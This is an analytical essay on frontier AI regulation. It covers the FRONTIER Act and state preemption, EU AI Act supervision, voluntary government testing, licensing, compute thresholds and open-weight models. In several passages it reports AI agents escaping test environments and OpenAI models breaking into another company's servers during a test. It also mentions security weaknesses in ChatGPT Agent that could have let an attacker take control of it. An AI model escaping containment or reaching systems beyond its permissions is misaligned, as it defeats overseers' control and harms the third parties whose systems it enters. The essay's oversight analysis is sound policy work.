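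CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate, from November 2025, covers state AI laws in general, so it is hardly evidence for overriding a few rules on catastrophic risk. Security is a better argument for a single standard. If several states each required their own audit, more people would see a developer's most sensitive secrets, which would increase the risk of a leak.

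On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force. For example, Newsom's expert panel wants California to require incident reports within 48 hours, while the federal deadline would be 72 hours. Trahan's revision would let California adopt the shorter deadline, which the July text would not allow.

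Other comparisons would be harder. If a state required brief public reports of incidents and the federal act required long confidential ones, it would not be obvious which law protected people more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, would reduce the problem by having Congress match the strongest state protections, giving states less reason to go beyond the federal law.

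### The bill in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the various AI bills could go to a House vote together in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Besides floor preemption, her version, whose full text is still unpublished, would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems build new models with little human involvement.

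The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to struggle even with their majorities, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him, so Obernolte's support matters beyond his own vote.

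## The case for a public authority with powers to inspect and restrict

A verification organisation under the FRONTIER Act could warn the government about a dangerous model but could not stop its release. Supporters of public supervision therefore want an authority that can make developers cooperate and, if necessary, keep a model off the market.

The most practical reason to give a public authority these powers is to secure access to models. A private evaluator needs a contract, which the developer can decline to sign, whereas a state can fine a developer that refuses access. In May 2026, the European Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, and its access depended on each company's willingness. Its officials had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model that had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity, but still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The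 EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered them access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

Another reason for a public authority is that some decisions about releasing models are political. Suppose a model could speed up vaccine research and also help an attacker make a pathogen. Experts can estimate both effects, but they have no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept in return for the benefit. Voters can replace the politicians who appoint a regulator, but they have no such control over an audit firm. They have less control over a regulator that works in secret.

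### Supervision, emergency restriction and approval

Public authorities can have powers of different strength, and one law can combine them.

| | Supervision | Emergency restriction | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the authority does** | Checks whether developers meet their duties and penalises breaches | Suspends or limits a model that poses an immediate danger | Decides whether the developer may release the model |
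| **Who has to make the case** | The authority must show a breach | The authority must show a danger | The developer must show that the model is safe enough |
| **What happens if the authority does nothing** | The model stays on the market | The model stays on the market | The model stays off the market |
| **Example** | The EU's AI Act | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Licences for new medicines |

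An understaffed authority will miss dangerous models if it supervises developers without approving each release, and delay harmless ones if it must approve them first. The EU chose supervision, with the power to withdraw models if necessary. Many of the duties it places on developers begin before release, but they don't have to wait for permission to release a model.

### How the EU supervises a new model

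Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with the lenient pathogen test, is American and wants to sell a new model in the EU. It expects the model to pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission and can attach arguments that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Larkfield could ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with new reasons, under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

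The Act states the duties for such models in a few lines. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to explain how a company can meet them, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) covers severe risks. If Larkfield signs, it must first write a safety framework, normally within four weeks of its notification, and give the AI Office a copy. The framework divides risk into tiers and sets out the safeguards for each. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template based on the Code. The template also has sections on which risks the company will accept and when it expects to reach higher tiers.

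Larkfield then assesses the model for the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each one, Larkfield has to work out how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, Larkfield must reduce the risk before going ahead. Its methods must generally be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. The AI Office could use this standard to challenge Larkfield's limit of 150 expert answers about pathogens, even if the company had kept to it.

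Outside evaluators must test the model too. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the requirement, they should get access to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need that version because a model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them. Larkfield can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is as safe as one already evaluated this way, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. While evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many companies.

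Larkfield must send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model, with its test results, safeguards and reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In some cases it can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, so the model may already have millions of users when the office's staff find a weak argument.

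After release, Larkfield has to monitor the model and report serious incidents. The Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Unlike in California, the theft of weights counts even if nobody is hurt.

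OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Companies that refuse must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

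### What the Commission can order

The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. According to the Commission in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office's staff have been discussing compliance with developers since August 2025 and still prefer this approach. Since 2 August 2026, they have also been able to use formal powers when talks are not enough.

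The mildest power is to request documents and other information (the European Commission's *Article 91* page). A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states. It can request access to the model through an interface or to its source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation (the European Commission's *Article 92* page).

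The Commission can then request that the developer correct a breach, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a company that ignores a request. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can instead offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page explains. None of these articles sets a deadline for the Commission to act, so a dangerous model could remain available while officials gather evidence.

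Companies that build on a model can help the AI Office find problems. On 31 July 2026 the Office opened the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The software firms behind the faulty hospital, bank and school products could use this channel, and the AI Office could connect their cases, which sector regulators could not do. But the firms would have to allege a breach of the Act. A fault in the model is not automatically a breach, although concealing it in the documentation could be.

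### The Commission's record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these companies may have had a good excuse, but the number of them suggests that a published duty achieves little until somebody checks compliance.

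The Commission does not want to rely only on what companies tell it. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that by mid-September it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. An authority gains little from the power to demand access to a model if it has nowhere safe to run it.

On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had left test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This limits the argument about access, because a state can make a company hand over its records,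 but they will not show what its agents did if the company failed to monitor them.

Both companies had replied by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or restricted any model.

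A case against the two companies would raise the difficult legal question of whether the Act applies to models that escaped during internal tests. The Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. But KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that developers of models with systemic risk also have to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. If the exemption prevailed, the EU's supervision would have a gap where the most serious known incidents of 2026 took place. Four months is too short to judge the regime, but this case would be a good test of it.

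### Testing by agreement

Britain and the United States built up government testing without a law compelling developers to take part. By May 2026, Britain's AISI had tested Mythos directly, while European authorities knew very little about the model. AISI's technical skill seems to have mattered more to Anthropic than the prospect of EU enforcement.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one working day. A company has good reason to welcome this help, and engineers may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them.

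The voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is similar. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order explicitly rules out using the arrangement as a licence or permit.

Voluntary testing works well when the company and the government both want to find problems, but less well when they disagree about whether a problem should delay a release. It can also stop for reasons unrelated to safety, as AISI found when the Trump administration blocked foreign testers. Testers who rely on a company for access to its next model also have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. Britain would gain most from giving legal powers to its institute, which already has the skills to test models. The EU already has legal powers but needs to develop the skills to use them.

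### Permission before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* discussed licensing as a stricter option than supervision. A developer would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and would keep it only if it met safety standards. Because danger can arise before release, the paper suggested that governments might also license development. Before a large training run, a developer would have to assess the risks, protect its model weights from theft and keep a register of incidents. The government could subsidise smaller companies' costs so that these requirements don't shut them out.

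The paper made licensing conditional on both evidence of possible large-scale harm and signs that other kinds of regulation were inadequate. It described licences as potentially excessive for the models of 2023. Models have since broken into real companies' systems, which makes large-scale harm easier to imagine. It is much less clear that other regulation has failed, since the EU began using its powers only in August and the United States has no federal equivalent.

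Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a narrower kind of approval. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

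If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This keeps companies from waiting indefinitely, but Congress could turn the reviews into a formality by giving the agency too few staff. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless it passes before then.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, have discussed a different approach. Their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and the extent of the government's power was still undecided. If the government could block releases but developers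 did not need its approval, a model that nobody reviewed would go ahead.

### The comparison with medicines

Supporters of approval often point to medicines. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a similar regime for foundation models. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe enough, and regulators would examine the evidence directly at several points in development and after release. Fees from developers would help pay for the regime.

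Regulating foundation models resembles regulating drugs in some important ways. A patient cannot test a pill at home, and a hospital cannot test a language model for every danger, so both depend on evidence from the manufacturer. Requiring approval gives the manufacturer a reason to produce that evidence. Drug makers also test in stages, starting with a small group of people before moving to a larger one. A developer can do the same by first releasing a model to a few hundred people and watching what they do with it.

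The comparison with drug regulation fails when the regulator has to decide what a successful test proves. Doctors may prescribe a drug for something other than its stated use, but they cannot change the molecule. A model's customers, however, can retrain it, connect it to new tools or use it for a purpose that nobody tested.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. The estimate applies to later patients because they resemble those in the trial. A developer could send its model 3,000 ordinary requests and get no dangerous answers, but an attacker will look for an unusual request that produces one. Even without attackers, a model that answers 100 million requests a day could fail nearly 100,000 times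 a day at a failure rate just under one in 1,000.

A drug awaiting approval also cannot break into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did during a test. A review at the point of release would have come too late to prevent that. *Frontier AI Regulation* offers two better comparisons for this danger, both involving rules that cover the research itself. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can fly it, and most laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow safety rules and accept inspections.

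The medicines comparison is therefore a good argument for making developers prove their claims and release models in stages, but it gives little support for treating approval as proof of safety, especially if customers then take fewer precautions of their own.

### Broad principles or specific rules

An authority with any of these powers needs a standard to apply. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and more predictable for companies, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more work to enforce, because somebody has to judge each case.

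They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. More requirements should become rules as knowledge improves. This advice depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules.

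The EU Code roughly follows this plan. It sets a broad standard for safety measures but fixed deadlines for incident reports, because missed deadlines are easy to verify. Duties that depend on dates, records or access can be fixed rules from the start. Deciding how many expert answers about pathogens are too many takes more judgement.

The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can apply principles well. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise, yet principles demand more of it than simple rules do. If the AI Office cannot tell a good risk assessment from a bad one, a principle leaves the decision with the developer, much as California's law does. A weak authority may do better with a few clear rules until it has hired enough specialists, even if they are cruder than its experts would like.

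### Expertise, delay and influence

AI companies can pay those specialists more than governments do. But governments can appoint some of them as independent experts, as the Commission can. Governments also have their own knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, though it is spread across agencies. The NSA, for example, knows a great deal about breaking into computers but would need help to judge a model's answers about pathogens. This is a reason to start with the few most capable models and the dangers that officials already understand.

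Delay is a more serious objection to approval than to supervision. If a developer substantially modified its model every two months, a full 60-day review under Gottheimer's bill would take up the whole interval. The review could also delay safety improvements, since a large change to a model's safeguards might count as a substantial modification. Regulators could let such changes go ahead and review them afterwards. They could also allow a limited release during the review, which would produce evidence about real use while limiting the number of people exposed.

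Regulators can also become too close to the companies they supervise. Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, or hear its arguments more often than anyone else's. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests waiting periods before former officials can work for regulated companies, rotating staff between roles, using independent experts and involving a wide range of groups in writing the rules. Rotation has a drawback in a field with so few specialists, because it moves people away from subjects they have only just mastered. Fees from developers are less dangerous than they look if a law sets the amount, because an unhappy company cannot take its money to a more lenient regulator.

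Political misuse is harder to prevent. A government could delay the model of a company that had criticised it, or approve a friendly company's model too easily. Secret national-security reviews would make such misuse difficult to detect. Narrow legal grounds, written reasons, short deadlines and quick court appeals would help, and the FRONTIER Act attaches several of these conditions to its final emergency orders. An authority could also publish its decision and main reasons without revealing how to misuse the model.

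Washington already accuses the EU of unfairly targeting American companies. The Commission says its digital laws apply wherever a company is based, and in July 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under its online safety law, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). In the same month it fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. These fines show that the Commission will penalise companies from more than one country, including American ones, despite pressure from Washington. They are weaker evidence of how it will enforce the AI Act, because most of the leading AI developers are American and a serious case could become a trade dispute. Such pressure is more likely to make the Commission too cautious than too harsh, and if it never opened a case, a court would have no decision to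 review.

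## Which developers, models and harms the duties should cover

An authority can inspect or restrict only the companies that a law covers, so the law needs a test for which companies to cover. Legislators have tried tests based on training compute, a model's measured capability, the number of users, and the company's revenue or spending. These are all proxies for danger, and a law that relies on the wrong one will miss dangerous models or burden harmless ones.

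### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the case for thresholds based on training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can check it too, because it depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Few organisations can afford that, so a high threshold spares most small firms and universities without a special exemption.

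Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter to find models that warrant a notification and a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Evaluations and risk assessments would then show which safeguards the developer needs.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as training methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 27 months, since a tenfold saving requires about 3.3 halvings. The threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. The plausible range is five to 14 months per halving, so the tenfold saving could take 17 to 47 months, which is too uncertain for a legislature to write a reliable schedule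 of reductions in advance.

Developers also use more compute after the initial training run than they once did. Brundage and colleagues point to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and to test-time compute, which a model uses while working on an answer. A version of Illinois's SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with that of the original training run. It doesn't list test-time compute, so a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP stays below the threshold however long its developer lets it work on each problem.

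Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring ordinary models above it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but not lower them. According to the text from the US House of Representatives, she would have to review them every two years and consider advances in algorithms, but lowering the 10^26 FLOP threshold would require a new act of Congress. California's legislators removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General adjust who SB 53 covers, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The European Commission has more freedom, since it can raise or lower its threshold and designate individual models below it.

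### Capability and number of users

A law could avoid the problem with compute by measuring what models can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. This definition adapts to new training methods, but if progress slows, hardly any new model will beat last year's best, and models that are already dangerous may no longer be covered. A company also can't be sure that the rules apply to a model until it has trained and tested it, which is too late for duties that should begin during training.

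General tests can also miss specialised models. A model trained on biological data might do badly on a broad test and still help someone make a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for particular risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order took this approach, setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act has no such lower threshold, and it covers only models designed for "generality of output".

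The number of users shows how many people a fault could reach. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by Ball (2025), would cover developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year, if minors may foreseeably use their products. These developers would have to publish the rules governing their models' behaviour and their measures against self-harm and sexual content. Broadband Breakfast reports that Utah's unsuccessful HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan. Those with a chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could reach would also have had to publish a child protection plan.

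User numbers are a good trigger for duties that address harms that grow with a model's audience, but a poor one for dangers that a single user can cause, and useless for a model that its developer uses only internally.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating companies instead of models. They think many of the risks come from what a frontier company does as a whole, including its internal experiments and security. A trigger based on one model's properties also becomes outdated when developers find another way to make models more capable. A company's spending on AI research and development is a more stable sign that it is working at the frontier, whatever methods it uses. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages risk, whether or not any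 one loan exceeds a certain size.

Ball's draft statute applies this idea to safety frameworks. A developer would have to publish one if it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 36 months. This would include a laboratory that had never released a product, but not a company that spent only $50 million imitating a leading model, even if the copy was nearly as dangerous. Companies could also dispute which spending counts, because the draft includes only spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. A newly covered company would have 120 days to publish its framework, starting when its audited accounts first recognise the spending, which could be months after it spent the money.

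The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which must meet thresholds for both revenue and spending. Spending alone would be a better test, because revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. Under the Act, a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would never count as large, even though regulation is most useful in that case because the laboratory may keep its most capable models in-house.

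Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework under which Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth at least $1 billion, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company". A company's value can also double in one funding round without any change to its models.

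### The current thresholds

The three state laws use materially identical thresholds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold but different tests of company size.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Company size for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | No size test |
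| **California, SB 53** | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| **New York, RAISE Act as amended** | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
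| **FRONTIER Act, July text** | Bill, not law | More than 10^26 FLOP | *Large*: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. *Very large*: over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

The American size tests include a company's affiliates, so a developer can't avoid them by splitting itself up. The EU also uses a lower compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, for its basic duties on general-purpose models, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

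### Three developers

Suppose three developers release models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois in 2027. Ashdown has many customers and a fairly efficient model. Millrace has raised a lot of money but sells little. The third is Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose framework passed a compliance audit but not an adequacy assessment.

| | Ashdown | Millrace | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
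| **Training compute** | 4×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP |
| **Revenue** | $900 million a year | $60 million over 36 months | $30 billion a year |
| **AI spending over 36 months** | $800 million | $1.2 billion | $40 billion |
| **EU AI Act** | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| **The three state laws** | Not covered | Basic duties | Basic and heavier duties |
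| **FRONTIER Act, if enacted** | Not covered | Large: safety framework and annual audit | Very large: also a licensed verification organisation |

Ashdown would have no duties under the American frontier laws despite its revenue, because the size tests matter only once a developer has passed the compute threshold. If it used another 7×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1×10^26 and all the heavier state duties would apply. The federal bill would still impose only its basic duties, since Ashdown has spent less than $1 billion.

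Millrace averages $20 million in revenue a year, so the states would treat it as a small frontier developer. It would have to publish basic information about its model and report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework. Congress would treat it as a large developer and require a framework and an audit. If its revenue fell to $49 million over the 36 months, those duties would end, even though its model would be as dangerous as before.

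The federal treatment of Millrace is better. Its model took more than half as much compute as Larkfield's, and a company that can spend $1.2 billion on AI can afford an audit. The federal bill would also respond faster to growth, because it checks a company's size on the first day of every month. If Millrace's revenue jumped to $2 billion in early 2027, California would not treat it as large until January 2028.

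### Modified and open-weight models

If Millrace publishes its model's weights, it gives up control over how the model is later used, so its duties must take effect mainly before release. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification if the release calls for a new risk assessment. Millrace would then need a new transparency report, even if it had already sold access to the model for months.

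It is less clear who should answer for a modified copy. The EU's usual indicator is whether the modification used a third of the original model's training compute. For Millrace's model, that would be 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A student who removed the safeguards for a few hundred dollars would use far less. CMS notes that the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so the Commission could argue that removing safeguards qualifies. Even if the student were held responsible, they could do little about copies that other people had already downloaded.

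The American definitions count fine-tuning compute together with the compute used for the original training. Read literally, they could make any fine-tuned copy of Millrace's model a frontier model, and the student a frontier developer. It is more natural to count only the compute that a person used herself, but the definitions don't make this clear. A draft amendment on the Illinois General Assembly website would have relieved the original developer of responsibility for strangers' versions. It would have covered a modifier who met the definition "with respect to that modified or derivative version", but that wording still leaves open whose compute counts. Ball's draft avoids the problem by treating the student as the developer of her version but requiring a safety framework from her only if she had also spent $1 billion.

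Duties before release should be stricter the more danger an open model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring this "marginal risk". If a search engine already gives harmful instructions, for example, a model that can repeat them adds little. An assessor first identifies a threat, then asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences work. The next steps are to look for evidence that an open model makes the threat worse, ask how easily society could defend against the increase, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too weak to determine the marginal risk. This was a reason to doubt both confident warnings about open models and confident reassurance.

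The method can also miss risk that builds up over a series of releases. Each new model may pass the comparison because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, even as the total increase becomes large. A regulator should therefore compare a new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rivals.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "high" risk level, though it may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenAI also let outside experts criticise drafts of the assessment. This evidence supports the release of gpt-oss, but not the release of a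 much more capable model in 2027.

Some evidence suggests that developers can build safeguards that survive release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A duty to consider such measures makes sense only before training, when the developer can still change the data.

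Few open-weight developers have had their work checked as thoroughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described outside assessment at Meta, Mistral and xAI as variable, and said they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. A law can require outside testing of models that these developers offer in its territory, but will be hard to enforce against a foreign company once people have copied the weights.

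### Catastrophic and everyday harms

The state laws define catastrophic risk in virtually identical terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident therefore applies in all three states. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also requires the harm to occur in particular ways, such as through help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. It does not count falls in share prices as property damage. Ball would set the threshold at more than 100 people.

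The "single incident" condition excludes harms that are large only in total. If the faulty hospital model omitted allergies in 60 hospitals and one patient died in each, no single incident would reach the limit. A hiring model that rejected 100,000 older applicants would not be covered either. The EU's broader concept of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, although its Code of Practice names only four risks that every signatory must examine.

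Supporters of a narrow scope can argue that existing laws and sector regulators already deal with discrimination and privacy, while no existing body is responsible for preventing a model from escaping. A short list of severe risks also lets a new agency concentrate its few experts where mistakes are irreversible. Supporters of a wider scope reply that everyday harms are already happening and affect far more people.

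State legislators have paid more attention to these harms than to catastrophes. Of the 1,102 AI bills that MultiState (2025) tracked that year, about a dozen concerned AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophes, compared with 33 broad consumer-protection bills and 320 about deepfakes. But legislators have not always kept the protections they passed. Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

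The everyday harms differ too much for a single duty to cover them all. Discrimination depends heavily on the deployer, which chooses the criteria and can see the outcomes, so the deployer should keep the main duty, while the developer should supply test results and correct faults in the model. Privacy is partly the developer's responsibility, because only the developer can keep personal data out of the original training. The case for a new duty is strongest for dependence on a chatbot, because the developer often provides the chatbot directly to the public, with no hospital, bank or school in between.

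These duties don't need a compute threshold, because a small model can discriminate, reveal personal data or encourage dependence. For chatbots, the number of users is a much better trigger. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill Didech introduced in Illinois, would have covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. One law can cover both groups if each has its own trigger.

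A narrow federal law does more damage if it also blocks broader state laws. Ball's draft would stop states for three years from imposing new duties on how developers build and release models in areas including discrimination and mental health. Yet its safety frameworks would cover only catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws only on catastrophic risk, so states could still address other harms.

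### Compliance costs and competition

There is little direct evidence on what the frontier laws cost. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, with another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's value. But the estimate was for applications such as hiring tools, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model for biological weapons risks.

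The effect on competition depends on how much of the cost is fixed. Suppose that a safety framework, an audit and incident reporting cost $4 million a year at any company. That would be 20% of Millrace's revenue and about 0.01% of Larkfield's, though only 1% of Millrace's AI spending. Penalties could be more serious, because the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation for breaches of its transparency and audit duties, with each day counting separately. Twenty days in breach could therefore cost Millrace a year's revenue, which Larkfield earns in about six hours. A court should take the company's size into account when it sets the penalty.

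Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies of all sizes, shows that privacy rules can favour large firms, at least for a while. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors and were more likely to keep the biggest ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

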